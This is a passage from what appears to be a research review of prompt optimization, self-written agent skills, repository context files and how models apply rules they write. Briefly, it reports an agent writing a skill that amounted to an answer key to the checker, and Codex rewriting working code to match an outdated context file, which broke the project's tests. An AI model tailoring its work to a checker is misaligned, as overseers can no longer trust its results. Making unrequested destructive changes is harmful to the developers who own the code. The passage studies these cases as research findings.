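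$$\frac{n-1}{\sqrt n}\,s=\frac{2}{\sqrt 3}\times 1.03\approx 1.19.$$

The model must therefore have solved at least 32.6% of the puzzles with the printed prompt. The three examples raised the score by more than six points without any written advice.

It is less clear what the model took from the examples. All three answers are checks, and two of them are checkmate. The two solved positions that Lesort and colleagues print from a MIPROv2 prompt also have checks as their answers. Examples like these could make a model more likely to play checks even if no sentence in the prompt tells it to. That would fit the gains across the three models whose results Lesort and colleagues break down by type of puzzle, which were greatest on short puzzles and those with checkmate in two moves. But two of those models had GEPA prompts, and short puzzles are also the easiest to improve on. Counting how often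 Flash Lite plays a check with and without the examples would test this directly.

The examples might also have helped Flash Lite format its answers. With the seed prompt, 4.9% of its moves were illegal or unreadable. If the examples had eliminated all of these, and the repaired answers had been correct as often as the others, its score would have risen by about a tenth at most, to 29%, because most of the puzzles it solves probably need only one or two moves. On this estimate, better formatting could account for about a third of the gain.

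### GEPA's written advice

Lesort and colleagues don't print any of their GEPA prompts. A blog post, *Trying out the GEPA prompt optimizer with chess puzzles*, includes a complete one from a much smaller trial, with GPT-4.1 Mini as the target model and GPT-5 as the optimizer. The prompt is roughly a thousand words long, and much of it explains how to read the position code, how to write a move, and when castling and other special moves are legal. Its strategic advice centers on the order "checks > captures > strong threats > quiet moves" and includes a reminder to look for the opponent's best reply, both of which are standard teaching.

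The prompt is easy to read and gives sound chess advice, but the score barely changed. The rule about "unknown" on the logic puzzles, by contrast, was false yet seemed to help. The chess trial had only five training and five validation puzzles, so it could not have detected a moderate improvement.

Some of the prompt does reflect the target model's mistakes. GPT-4.1 Mini tends to put pieces on the wrong squares when it reads the position code, and the prompt repeatedly tells it to confirm which square a piece is on and check that nothing blocks its path. A reader could learn about the model's weaknesses from these rules. The model may not be able to follow them, however, and the blog's author suspects that prompting may not fix errors in reading the board.

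The advice about checks and captures probably wasn't learned from the puzzles. The feedback in the blog's trial consisted of the best move, the opponent's best reply and an engine score, so GPT-5 most likely supplied the standard advice from its general knowledge. In Lesort and colleagues' experiment, the advice could also have come from the researchers. When a target model made a legal but wrong move, the feedback to GEPA included the sentence "Reassess forcing checks, captures, threats, and replies," which the optimizer model can copy into the prompt. Agrawal and colleagues also allow explanations written by people in the feedback. A reader who finds sensible advice in a GEPA prompt therefore needs to see the feedback before concluding that the advice came from the search.

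Pandey, Ye and Li (2026), in *Beyond the Answer*, saw prompts develop similarly when they ran a version of GEPA on formal algebra proofs and graduate-level science questions. The prompts went from describing the task to coaching the model on how to do it, and roughly doubled in length. They also came to include textbook knowledge, such as Eisenstein's criterion, a test for whether a polynomial can be factored. Pandey and colleagues conclude that longer prompts of this kind tend to bring out better reasoning. But length isn't required, since the largest gain in the chess results came from some of the shortest prompts.

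Advice about how to think may also have little effect on a model that answers immediately. With the seed prompt, Flash Lite, DeepSeek and three of the other models used only 12 to 15 tokens per move, too few to work through the opponent's replies in writing. Lesort and colleagues do not report answer lengths under the optimized prompts, so DeepSeek's 1.8-point gain with GEPA could come from the advice itself or from more reasoning of any kind.

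### When examples do better than instructions

For Flash Lite, the two methods that added only examples achieved 80% and 91% of SIMBA's gain, while GEPA's instructions added just 0.7 points. DeepSeek instead gained 1.8 points with GEPA and less than half a point with examples alone. Qwen and Jev benefited from both, but somewhat more from instructions. These comparisons are suggestive but not controlled, because Lesort and colleagues ran each optimizer at its recommended settings, which allow very different amounts of search.

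In an older study, *Teach Better or Show Smarter?*, Wan, Sun and colleagues (2024) made the comparison on more equal terms. They gave several instruction optimizers the same number of prompt evaluations, then tried different ways of choosing examples from the target model's own correct answers. On more than 20 tasks with Google's PaLM 2, the unoptimized instruction "Let's think step by step" with well-chosen examples did better than optimized instructions with random examples. Optimizing both worked best. They also report that instruction optimizers sometimes wrote examples into the instructions, and that these examples contributed more than the rest of the text.

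The models in that study are several generations old, and its examples included any reasoning the model had written before the answer. The printed chess examples show only the move. A series of bare answers might lead a model to reason less, which may be why BFS's examples did the most harm to the two models that reasoned at length. With the seed prompt, Luna used about 1,500 tokens per move and Muse Spark about 8,200, and BFS lowered their scores by 8.5 and 3.0 points respectively. Muse Spark was also the only model that became cheaper to run with its best prompt, which is consistent with this explanation, but it is only a guess without the length of Luna's answers under BFS's prompt.

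The data a model receives can matter more than either kind of guidance. In *APO-DD*, Takada, Okatsu and colleagues (2026) adapted GEPA to separate the overlapping conversations in a group chat. The search could rewrite the task instructions or the program that lays out the chat for the model. With Qwen3.5 9B, changing the layout improved the average score under all four ways of setting up the task. Changing the instructions did not always help, even though the new versions contained detailed rules and examples. The best layout also included a few instructions, such as telling the model to consider links in meaning as well as matching speakers, although the optimizer model was told not to put any there. Takada and colleagues did not measure how much these instructions contributed.

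### An ablation for the chess prompts

Sorting a prompt's text into categories shows what the search added, but a category's share of the characters doesn't measure how much it contributed to the gain. The printed SIMBA prompt adds only one kind of material, so the gain can be attributed to that material. If a prompt mixes advice, examples and formatting, measuring each one's contribution requires an ablation.

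Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, automated this for the solved examples in a prompt that asks a model to turn programming requests into logical formulas. Their program deletes a piece of the examples, keeps the deletion if the formulas stay the same, and repeats with smaller pieces until no single remaining piece can be deleted without changing the formulas. Across six models, it removed an average of 65.3% of the characters. The models mostly needed the labels and formulas, not the ordinary prose. However, the program checked each deletion against only two test cases, so some of the deleted text might matter for other requests.

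The requirement that the output stay the same would not suit chess, where the aim is to find out what improved the answers. A simple alternative is to test four versions of a prompt: the seed, the seed with the new advice, the seed with the examples, and the seed with both. If their scores are $S_0$, $S_A$, $S_E$ and $S_{AE}$, the gains from advice alone and examples alone are $S_A-S_0$ and $S_E-S_0$. The quantity

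$$S_{AE}-S_A-S_E+S_0$$

measures how much the combination adds beyond the sum of the two separate gains. A positive value would mean that the advice and the examples reinforce each other, as Wan and colleagues found for their tasks. A negative value would mean that they partly do the same job.

Two further versions would help explain why the examples work. One would replace the correct answers with other legal moves. Any remaining gain would then have to come from the format or the mere presence of examples. The other would use examples in which the best move is not a check. If the gain disappeared, the original examples probably worked by encouraging checks.

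Running all six versions three times with Flash Lite would cost less than five dollars at the seed prompt's rate of about 17 cents per 1,000 positions. The 559 test puzzles contain 1,439 positions. Longer prompts would cost somewhat more.

### Moving a prompt to another model

Sound chess advice should help any model that can follow it. To test how much the prompts depended on a particular model, Lesort and colleagues ran the best changed prompt for each of seven models on the other models. Of the 49 combinations, 31 had higher average scores than the seed, 16 had lower scores and two were unchanged.

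Jev's prompt improved the scores of all seven other models, by between 0.18 and 3.10 points. DeepSeek solved 17.6% of the puzzles with it, compared with 16.3% using the prompt from the best optimizer run on DeepSeek itself. Flash Lite's prompt, which had brought the largest gain on its own model, lowered the scores of five of the seven others.

Jev's prompt may have transferred so well because Jev, unlike the other models, chooses from the list of legal moves and writes no text. Its answers are always legal and readable, so a prompt could not raise its score by correcting the format, and the search had to find something else that helped. Lesort and colleagues did not test this explanation.

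The prompts for this experiment were chosen by their scores on the test puzzles, and transfer was then measured on the same puzzles. This exaggerates each prompt's gain on its own model, because the top prompt's score was partly luck. The bias should be smaller for the other models, whose scores weren't used in the choice, but a prompt that happens to suit these puzzles may do so on several models. Testing on new puzzles would remove the problem, and Lesort and colleagues have released scripts for making them.

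Prompts transfer unevenly on other tasks too. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) moved optimized system prompts between models and tested them on 400 items that required judging whether one statement follows from another. Accuracy fell by an average of 1.4% relative to the receiving model's own baseline, and the prompts changed the model's answers on about 10% of the items.

In the group-chat experiment, the learned layouts transferred to a new model less well than the learned instructions, even though they had worked better on the original one. The layouts had helped Qwen every time, but most scored below the seed when Takada and colleagues tested them on Gemma 4 12B. The instructions had helped Qwen less reliably, but on Gemma they beat the seed in all three cases where the search had changed them. Takada and colleagues ran only one search per setting, so this pattern might not hold up in a larger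 experiment. It resembles the chess results, where Flash Lite's prompt was highly effective for Flash Lite but poorly suited to most other models.

Pandey and colleagues make the stronger claim that GEPA finds reasoning strategies specific to one model. They optimized prompts on DeepSeek V3.2 and tested them on three other models. In three of the six comparisons, a hand-written prompt scored higher than the learned one. But each of those differences is a single problem, because the reported percentages correspond to 36 problems per benchmark. The learned prompts scored higher than GEPA's starting prompt in four comparisons and the same in two. The results do not show that the strategies fail on other models.

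### From puzzles to play

Lesort and colleagues also tested whether better puzzle solving led to better chess. Flash Lite, DeepSeek and Qwen each played 30 short games against Stockfish with the seed prompt and 30 with their best learned prompt. The games began from ten standard positions, and the model made at most ten moves per game. Lesort and colleagues measured how much worse each legal move was than the engine's best choice, in hundredths of a pawn.

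| Model | Average loss per move, seed | Average loss per move, learned | Games lost by checkmate, seed | Games lost by checkmate, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Lite | 56 | 53 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| DeepSeek | 4,608 | 4,517 | 9 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Qwen | 7,094 | 7,030 | 14 of 30 | 9 of 30 |

None of the three models showed a significant improvement in move quality. The averages for DeepSeek and Qwen are a crude measure because a few blunders determine them. A queen is worth about 900 on this scale, while a move that allows or misses checkmate can count as a loss of many thousands. DeepSeek's median loss fell from 47 to 33 and Qwen's from 71 to 48, and both were checkmated less often. With only 30 games per prompt, these differences could be due to chance.

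Flash Lite provides a clearer comparison because it made few such blunders. Its puzzle score had risen by more than a quarter, but its median loss stayed at 8 and its average loss hardly changed. Illegal or unreadable moves rose from 5 of 278 attempts to 10 of 267, so there is no sign that the learned prompt made it answer more reliably in the required form.

A prompt can improve puzzle solving without improving play because puzzles and full games present different kinds of position. A puzzle always has a strong move to find, often a check or a capture, but the opening of a normal game usually has no such move, and an early check may just waste time. A preference for forcing moves would then raise the puzzle score, much as banning the answer "unknown" helps when most logic puzzles have a solution.

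## Instructions that agents write for themselves

The advice in the GEPA chess prompts probably came from the optimizer model's general knowledge, but GEPA still tested each prompt before keeping it. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write instructions for a task, then gave the task and the untested instructions to a fresh session of the same agent. The agents' success rates were 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points lower with these instructions than with none. Human-written instructions raised success rates by 18.2 to 24.8 points.

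The instructions were an agent skill, a folder of guidance for one type of task. Its main file, SKILL.md, contains a name, a one-line description and a procedure, and the folder may also include scripts and reference documents. The agent reads the description to decide whether to open the rest. Most public skills are plain prose. Li and colleagues downloaded 767,430, and about 60% consisted of SKILL.md alone.

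SkillsBench has 87 tasks, such as estimating flood risk or building a spreadsheet, and a program checks each result. The human-written skills had to apply to a class of tasks and could not contain the answer. Reviewers favored tasks that skills make much easier, and the quality of the skills was well above average, so human-written skills probably help more here than in everyday use.

### Advice written before any attempt

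In the first session, the agent received the task, its files and a general guide to writing skills. It was told to write skills for this type of task, but not to solve the task itself. The second session started with the skills but not the reasoning behind them. Nobody scored an attempt in between. The skills therefore drew mainly on what the model already knew, plus what it could learn from the files, which makes this a fairly direct test of plausible advice written without feedback.

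| Agent and model | No skill | Self-written skill | Human-written skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

The figures are percentages of tasks solved, with three runs per task. Each agent is missing three to eight of its 261 runs with self-written skills. If the missing runs were counted as failures, they could explain at most 1.1 points of the deficit for Claude Code and Codex, and 3.1 points for Gemini CLI.

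The first version of the paper, from February 2026, reported a much smaller effect. Self-written advice lowered the success rate by an average of 1.3 points across five older models, with changes ranging from −5.6 to +1.4 points. In that version, the agent wrote its advice and then did the task in the same session. Both versions found an average deficit, but it is unclear why it grew, because the models, the tasks and the procedure all changed between them.

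### What the self-written skills got wrong

Li and colleagues' first version describes advice that was too vague to help, such as "use pandas for data processing" with no mention of which functions to use from pandas, a common software library for handling tables. On manufacturing and finance tasks, the agents often didn't realize they needed a specialist method. The human-written skill for the flood task, by contrast, named the statistical distribution that US hydrologists use and the exact function calls for fitting it. Across 18 combinations of agent and model, it raised the success rate on that task from 1.9% to 68.5%.

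For the current version, Li and colleagues read a few runs, chosen because the results differed sharply between conditions. One task was to calculate the mass of an object from a 3D scan. The self-written skill listed as a "critical gotcha" that the coordinates were in millimeters, and included a script that converted them. The agent ran the script without questioning it and submitted a mass that was wrong by a factor of 1,000, although every other step was correct. The human-written skill contains a warning against exactly this assumption. The example is not clear-cut, however, because the benchmark's maintainers changed the checker ten days later to accept the millimeter interpretation as well.

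On a task of reading vital signs from radar data, the skill that the agent wrote for itself replaced several checks with a single script. The script's limits for a plausible result were so loose that it did not flag its own implausible output.

Other failures had little to do with the quality of the advice. In 10 of 12 audited runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened or mentioned the skill. Claude Code's two sessions shared one run, and on one task the agent was still writing the skill when the run ended. It had produced a correct solution while preparing the skill but had saved it only as a temporary file, in keeping with the instruction not to solve the task.

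The deficits in the table are better read as evidence that the whole process of writing a skill in advance did not help these agents. They don't measure how much harm bad advice does, because a skill that the agent never opens can't lower the score through its content.

The clearest success came from a skill that was a poor example of general advice. The task was to fix a web page whose layout jumped around. The agent inspected the application and wrote a skill that named the faulty components and every element the checker would examine. Li and colleagues describe the skill as an answer key.

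### Skills that drew on feedback

Two other experiments used most of the same tasks and found that self-written skills did help. In *MUSE-Autoskill* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents first attempted each task and wrote a skill only if an attempt succeeded. They then did the same task five more times with the skill. The paper's own agent, also called MUSE-Autoskill, improved from 46.95% to 53.42% on 75 tasks.

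*CoEvoSkills* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) used a longer testing cycle. One model session writes a skill and uses it to do the task. A separate session, which can't see the skill, writes tests for the output and explains any failures, and the first session revises the skill. Once the output passes these tests, the benchmark's real checker runs and returns only a pass or fail. The checker can run up to five times. With Claude Opus 4.6, the resulting skills raised the success rate from 30.6% to 71.1%.

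| When the agent wrote the skill | System | No skill | Self-written skill | Human-written skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any attempt | Codex | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| After a successful attempt | Codex | 44.8 | 47.5 | 57.6 |
| After a successful attempt, with further checks | MUSE-Autoskill | 47.0 | 53.4 | 59.7 |
| Before any attempt | Claude Code | 30.6 | 32.0 | 53.5 |
| During repeated testing and revision | CoEvoSkills | 30.6 | 71.1 | 53.5 |

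The two Codex rows come from Li and colleagues and Lin and colleagues, and both used GPT-5.5. The last two rows come from Zhang and colleagues. In both comparisons, skills did better when the writer had evidence of what worked. The Codex comparison is rough because the two experiments used different task sets and scoring.

The comparison depends on which tasks are counted. MUSE-Autoskill produced a usable skill for 47 of the 75 tasks, and Lin and colleagues scored the other 28 as zero. On the 47 tasks, the agent scored 74.92% without skills, 81.17% with human-written skills and 85.24% with its own. Together with the averages over all 75 tasks, these figures imply that on the other 28 it scored zero without skills and about 24% with human-written skills, so counting those tasks as zero did not lower the agent's result. The self-written skills made the agent more reliable at tasks it could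 already do, while human-written skills also helped it with some tasks it had never solved.

An agent can draw the wrong lesson even from a successful attempt. On a heating-control task, MUSE-Autoskill succeeded in four of five runs without a skill, but in only one of five with a skill it had written itself. The skill described a calibration method that had worked once but often failed when the simulator's random noise was different.

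Zhang and colleagues also gave the writer background documents that the 30.6% baseline did not have. Reading these documents without writing a skill brought the success rate to 42.4%, which is a fairer baseline. When they removed the session that explained failures but kept the pass-or-fail results from the real checker, the success rate was only 41.1%. These are single runs, but they suggest most of the gain came from detailed feedback. The research agent's prompts also brought little or no gain when Lumer and colleagues reduced the feedback to a single number.

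In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, feedback led the model to change its search method. The task was to find a planet's orbital period, to five decimal places, from measurements of a star's brightness. The model first adjusted the settings of a method that treats the planet's passage as a box-shaped dip in brightness. After failing the real checker twice, it switched to a method with a more realistic dip and added a second, finer search. The final skill worked in five out of five fresh runs. The human-written skills for the task listed both methods as options and covered the finer search in a two-line tip.

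Both experiments tested each skill on the task it came from, so neither shows that the skills would help on new tasks of the same type. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that this may overstate the gains they report. The skills did help other agents and models with the same tasks, but giving them a good solution to those tasks would also have helped.

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) also studied feedback in *Demystifying Agent Skills*. They had a model write each skill from five earlier attempts at the same task, and varied how many of those attempts had succeeded. Averaged over two agents and three benchmarks, the agents solved 53.0% of tasks without a skill, 73.8% with skills from five successes, and 45.7% with skills from five failures. The direction was the same in all six combinations of agent and benchmark. Telling the model which attempts had succeeded also helped. In one comparison,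 with three successes and two failures, the success rate was 74.6% with this information and 40.0% without it.

### Steadying a procedure or supplying knowledge

Jiang and colleagues also investigated why skills help. They assembled 528 sets of three runs on the same task: one with no guidance, one with a cleaned-up record of earlier attempts, and one with a skill that a model had written from those attempts. A language model read excerpts from the runs, along with the skill and the outcomes, and labeled the skill's effect as a usable procedure, concrete knowledge that the agent lacked, a warning about a pitfall, no meaningful use, or harm. It labeled 65.7% of cases "procedure" and 4.5% "knowledge".

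The definitions account for some of this difference. A procedure could be any useful ordering, checklist, sequence of tools or plan for checking the result, while knowledge counted only if the agent would otherwise have lacked it. Many texts would fit both definitions. The flood skill, for example, gives both the name of a distribution and a sequence of steps. A person checked the model's assignments for a related list of 12 types of behavior and agreed with 95.8% of them, but that check did not cover the labels used to calculate the 65.7%.

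The 65.7% figure is the share of runs in which the agent used a skill as a procedure, not the share that succeeded because of one. Some of those runs must have failed, since the success rate with skills was 61.9%. Only a comparison with other runs can show whether the skills helped. Without skills, the success rate was 59.1%, or about 15 fewer successes out of 528 runs.

A rule in a learned prompt can be useful even if it contains no new facts for the model, because a model can know how to do something and still not do it consistently. With skills, failures in setting up the software environment fell from 5.3% of runs to 0.2%, and failures to match the required output format fell from 7.4% to 3.2%. Wrong algorithms were about as common with skills (7.4%) as without them (8.3%).

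The skills contained procedures from earlier attempts at the same tasks, including which setup steps had worked, so their results don't show that advice such as "plan your work carefully" is useful. Jiang and colleagues tested something closer to generic advice on 26 command-line tasks by giving the agent a short plan based only on the task's instructions. The agent solved 47.7% of the tasks with the plan, 79.2% with a skill and, in what appears to be the same setting, 50.0% with no guidance. The plan described a sensible procedure but added nothing that the model couldn't have worked out for itself.

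A fixed procedure can also hurt performance. Jiang and colleagues found that the agent misapplied or ignored the skill in 10.0% of runs that had one. Li and colleagues report that human-written skills lowered the success rate on 13 of the 87 SkillsBench tasks, and suggest that a standard procedure sometimes replaced a better approach the agent would have found alone. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak because the largest loss was only 7.4 percentage points, or four runs out of 54.

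### Cutting skills down

If much of a skill is filler, it should be possible to shorten it without losing the benefit. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged*, tested this on 40 SkillsBench tasks by shortening human-written skills in several ways. In one method, a program kept only some of the original sentences. In another, a language model extracted the instructions and a script set them out again, either as plain text or under structured headings. Another version loaded only selected parts of the skill. GPT-5.4 Mini attempted each task three times with each version.

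| Version of the skill | Length in tokens | Tasks solved | Difference from the original, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | 0 | 26.7% | −15.8 |
| Original | 4,550 | 42.5% | 0 |
| Original sentences, some removed | 3,566 | 44.2% | +1.7 (−7.5 to +9.2) |
| Rewritten as plain text | 2,785 | 37.5% | −5.0 |
| Rewritten under headings | 2,981 | 29.2% | −13.3 (−22.5 to −4.2) |
| Selected parts only | 2,080 | 34.2% | −8.3 (−17.5 to 0.0) |

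Removing about a fifth of the text caused no measurable loss, but the interval is wide enough to include a loss of 7.5 points, nearly half of the original skill's benefit. The experiment also doesn't show that the deleted sentences were generic, because it compared only whole versions of the skill.

The version with headings did barely better than no skill. After correction for eight comparisons, its loss is not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.080). Xu and Wu suggest that a model restating a skill drops details whose use becomes clear only during the task. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the plain-text version contained the same instructions, was slightly shorter and did better, though that difference could also be due to chance.

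Every shortened version also cost at least as much per task as the original. The agent spent most of its tokens on its own work, and the provider charged a reduced rate for text it had already processed.

### Context files for code repositories

Software developers use similar text in context files, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which contain standing instructions for any agent that works on a particular repository (the collection of files that makes up a software project). More than 60,000 public repositories have a context file. Many coding agents can write the file automatically after looking through the code, again without testing whether it helps.

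*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough evaluation of these model-written files. It tested four combinations of agent and model, with and without one, on 300 programming tasks from well-known repositories and 138 from less familiar ones. With the files, the success rate was 0.5 points lower on the first set and 2 points lower on the second, differences that could easily be due to chance. The cost per task rose by 20% and 23%, respectively.

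The context files that developers had written for the less familiar repositories raised the success rate by 2.4 points compared with no file, though this could also be due to chance. The developers' files did significantly better than the model-written ones (p = 0.038).

The files did change how the agents worked. When a file mentioned uv, a tool that manages software packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when the file did not mention it. They also ran more tests and read more files. The instructions were therefore faithful, in that they changed behavior as their wording suggests, but not effective. Overviews of the code did not have even this effect, since agents with an overview took just as long to reach a file they needed to change as agents without one.

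Gloaguen and colleagues found that removing individual categories of instruction from the model-written files made no difference, and neither did the length of the file. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also found no benefit in a separate experiment with two agents. It explains that the agents failed mainly because they could not write the required code, and more information about the repository did not help with that. Models also already know a great deal about ordinary programming. In the first version of SkillsBench, even human-written skills added only 4.5 points on software engineering tasks, compared with 51.9 in healthcare.

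A context file can do more harm if it is out of date. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested Claude Code and Codex in repositories whose code no longer matched the context file. The agents followed the file in about 90% of their choices. In 20 of 80 runs, Codex rewrote existing code to match the file, and the project's tests then failed in 17 of those 20. Adding one sentence to the instructions raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4%.

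## Rules that a model writes but does not apply, and rules that conflict

Coding agents mostly followed their context files, even outdated ones. But a model can write a correct rule, have that rule in its prompt, and still give the wrong answer. In *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 work out the grammar of small invented languages from examples. A program that executed GPT-4's rules solved 85 of 100 tasks completely, while GPT-4 solved none when it applied the same rules itself.

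### Writing a rule and carrying it out

The method resembles a prompt search. GPT-4 gets a few examples of inputs and outputs and writes five rules that might connect them. An interpreter, an ordinary program, runs each rule on the examples, and the method keeps the rule that gets the most right. GPT-4 then gets the examples that rule got wrong, with the expected and actual outputs, and writes new versions. After at most three rounds, the interpreter runs the final rule on unseen items. Qiu and colleagues then gave GPT-4 its own final rule and the same unseen items, without the original examples, and asked it for the outputs.

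The experiments used four kinds of task. In MiniSCAN, the model translates phrases of an invented language into sequences of colors. In List Functions, it infers hidden operations on lists of numbers. In ACRE, it identifies which objects switch on a light, and in MiniARC, it transforms small colored grids. The figures below are percentages. A task counts as fully solved only if the model gets every unseen item in it right.

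| Task | Items right, examples but no rule | Items right, GPT-4 applies its rule | Items right, program executes the rule | Fully solved by GPT-4 with its rule | Fully solved by the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniSCAN | 61.7 | 67.6 | 93.3 | 0.0 | 85.0 |
| List Functions | 65.1 | 65.8 | 71.2 | 50.0 | 61.2 |
| ACRE | 64.0 | 77.8 | 82.5 | 47.0 | 59.0 |
| MiniARC | 33.1 | 10.8 | 18.7 | 5.4 | 14.6 |

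The zero for MiniSCAN exaggerates the gap. Each task has ten unseen items, so a model that gets 67.6% of them right, with random errors, would fully solve only about $0.676^{10}\approx 2\%$ of the tasks. The drop from 93.3% to 67.6% of items correct is a better measure, and it is still large. On List Functions, GPT-4 did about as well with only the examples as it did with the written rule.

A small grammar from the prompts that Qiu and colleagues used illustrates such an error. In it, "siun" means BLUE, and a phrase followed by "mcneilt" means that phrase three times, so "siun mcneilt" should give BLUE BLUE BLUE. If the model answered BLUE BLUE, it would have miscounted, even though both rules are right. If the second rule can apply to its own result, "siun mcneilt mcneilt" requires nine BLUEs, which gives the model more chances to miscount.

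If a model misapplies a correct rule, an optimizer that receives only the wrong output might change the rule. In GEPA and similar methods, the target model applies the rules instead of an interpreter, so a true rule that the model applies badly scores no better than a false one. Qiu and colleagues tried a version of their search in which GPT-4 also replaced the interpreter. On MiniSCAN, GPT-4 got 46.3% of items right, compared with 67.6% when it used rules that the interpreter had helped to find. There was no such loss on List Functions.

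The List Functions experiment by Qiu and colleagues suggests that GPT-4 understood much of the rules it wrote but could not carry out every step without error. Qiu and colleagues conclude instead that it failed to understand them. But GPT-4 wrote the rules in English and then translated them into Python so that the interpreter could run them, and the translations Qiu and colleagues inspected were often faithful. A model that can turn a rule into a working program has understood a good deal of it. Asking GPT-4 to think step by step did not help it apply the rules. GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 had the same weakness on MiniSCAN, but all these models date from 2023, so the size of the gap between writing and applying rules is weak evidence about current models.

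When GPT-4 revised a failing rule, it tended to add an exception for the latest example, much as longer searches accumulate narrow rules. It changed "Remove the value 2" to an instruction to remove 6 if present and otherwise 2. If the first idea was entirely wrong, these exceptions rarely led to the right one.

### Following a rule that is not true

GPT-4 followed its own rules much more consistently when they were easier to apply. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) gave it a word-learning task in which a made-up adjective such as "wudsy" describes some objects and not others, depending on their size, color and shape. GPT-4 saw sets of labeled objects, stated the rule it had inferred, and labeled the next set. On 34 rules that combine features with "and", "or" and "not", its labels agreed with its stated rule 96.3% of the time. After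 the last set, its stated rule was equivalent to the true one for only 15 of the 34 rules (44.1%).

In one case the true rule was "circle and blue", but GPT-4's final rule was "large and blue", which matched 85% of the labels GPT-4 had seen. The labels in the fourth column below are invented to show how the measurements can differ.

| Object | True rule | Stated rule | Model's label | Agrees with stated rule? | Correct? |
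|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large blue circle | Wudsy | Wudsy | Wudsy | Yes | Yes |
| Small blue circle | Wudsy | Not wudsy | Not wudsy | Yes | No |
| Large blue triangle | Not wudsy | Wudsy | Not wudsy | No | Yes |

Agreement measures whether the model's labels match its stated rule, while truth measures whether the stated rule matches the real one. A model can follow a false rule perfectly, or label an item correctly by departing from it. Loo and colleagues also ran a statistical model that searches through logical formulas, and it showed the opposite pattern. It found a formula equivalent to the true rule in 82.4% of cases, but its labels agreed with its best formula only 90.2% of the time because its design includes some random labeling.

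On a sample of rules that depend on comparing objects, such as "same color as another object", GPT-4's labels agreed with its stated rules 95.5% of the time, but it did not recover any of the 78 true rules. Its stated rules instead combined features of the objects it had seen.

Loo and colleagues take the high agreement as evidence that the stated rule and the labels come from a common representation inside the model. But GPT-4 wrote the rule first and then labeled the objects with that rule in view, so the agreement may show only that it can follow a simple rule it has just written. Its accuracy on the last quarter of the objects was 98.7% when it did not have to state a rule and 93.4% when it did. The rule apparently left out some of what GPT-4 had learned from the examples.

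The same caution applies to asking a target model which rule of a learned prompt it used. Its answer may match its behavior on nearly every item without showing that the rule is true, or that the model would behave differently if the rule were removed.

### Choosing the wrong rule

A learned prompt usually has many rules, and the model must first work out which one fits the item. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Instruction Following*, distinguish two kinds of error. In a triggering error, the model picks a rule that does not apply. In an execution error, it picks the right rule but draws the wrong conclusion from it. The "siun mcneilt" mistake would be an execution error.

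In one example from Sun and colleagues, the model had to say how Susan is related to Jennifer. It received three rules, each a long chain of relatives that ends in a conclusion. It correctly chose the third rule, but followed the chain only as far as Susan's brother Paul, and answered that Paul was Jennifer's daughter-in-law. This was an execution error, whereas choosing one of the other two rules would have been a triggering error. Sun and colleagues say that triggering errors are likely when a rule has complicated conditions, as here, and execution errors when the conditions are simple but the conclusion is surprising.

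Extra rules make it harder for a model to pick the one that applies, even if they are all true. On the family puzzles, GPT-4 Turbo answered 82.7% correctly when given only the relevant rule and 63.5% when also given two irrelevant ones. The same change lowered accuracy by only two points on sorting harmful texts into categories, where it is easier to see which rule fits.

The comparison also suggests a way to diagnose failures in a learned prompt, which is to take an item the target model gets wrong and rerun it with only the relevant rule. If the answer is now right, the other rules were interfering, and a clearer condition might help. If it is still wrong, the model can't carry out the rule and may need a worked example or a program that does the step for it. Sun and colleagues instead had the model name its rule before answering, which is quicker but relies on the model's own account.

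They also tested rules with deliberately false conclusions, to see whether models follow a rule or only use it to retrieve knowledge they already have. GPT-3.5 Turbo followed the false rules for sorting harmful texts every time. GPT-4 Turbo followed them in 12.9% of cases when it had one rule, and in 77.6% when it had three. These models are old, but the results show that it is hard to predict from a prompt's text alone whether a model will follow a false rule in it.

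### When two rules both apply

Sometimes more than one rule fits the item. That is harmless if a single answer can satisfy them all. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, give a precise test for when it isn't. Treat each rule as a condition $P$ and a requirement $Q$. Two rules are inconsistent if there is a possible situation $s$ such that

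$$P_1(s)\ \text{and}\ P_2(s)\ \text{hold, but no response satisfies both}\ Q_1(s)\ \text{and}\ Q_2(s).$$

The situation $s$ is called a witness. The rules include the surrounding text, so there is no inconsistency if an exception or a worked example elsewhere in the text resolves the conflict.

Xie and colleagues examined the August 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which is not a learned prompt but a long public description of how the company wants its models to behave. One rule requires the model to carry out a text transformation without comment if a program will read the output. Another requires it to point out false premises in a request. Each rule is sensible alone, but they conflict when a developer asks the model to translate "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" for an automated system. The model must either leave the error unmentioned, which breaks the second rule, or add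 a correction, which breaks the first.

Xie and colleagues divided the Model Spec into 405 rules. Checking every pair would have taken more than 80,000 comparisons, so they sorted the rules into 32 groups by topic. They compared only rules of equal rank, because the Model Spec already gives higher-ranking rules priority. Claude Opus 5 then searched each group for inconsistencies five times. In one version, it reported any conflicts it found. In the other, every report had to include a witness, an argument that no response could satisfy both rules, and an explanation of why the context didn't resolve the conflict. Two people judged the reports.

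| Text given to the model | Witness and arguments required? | Conflicts reported | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole document, in one prompt | No | 16 | 0 |
| Whole document, to a coding agent | No | 9 | 0 |
| Rules grouped by section | Yes | 8 | 1 |
| Rules grouped by topic | No | 221 | 3 |
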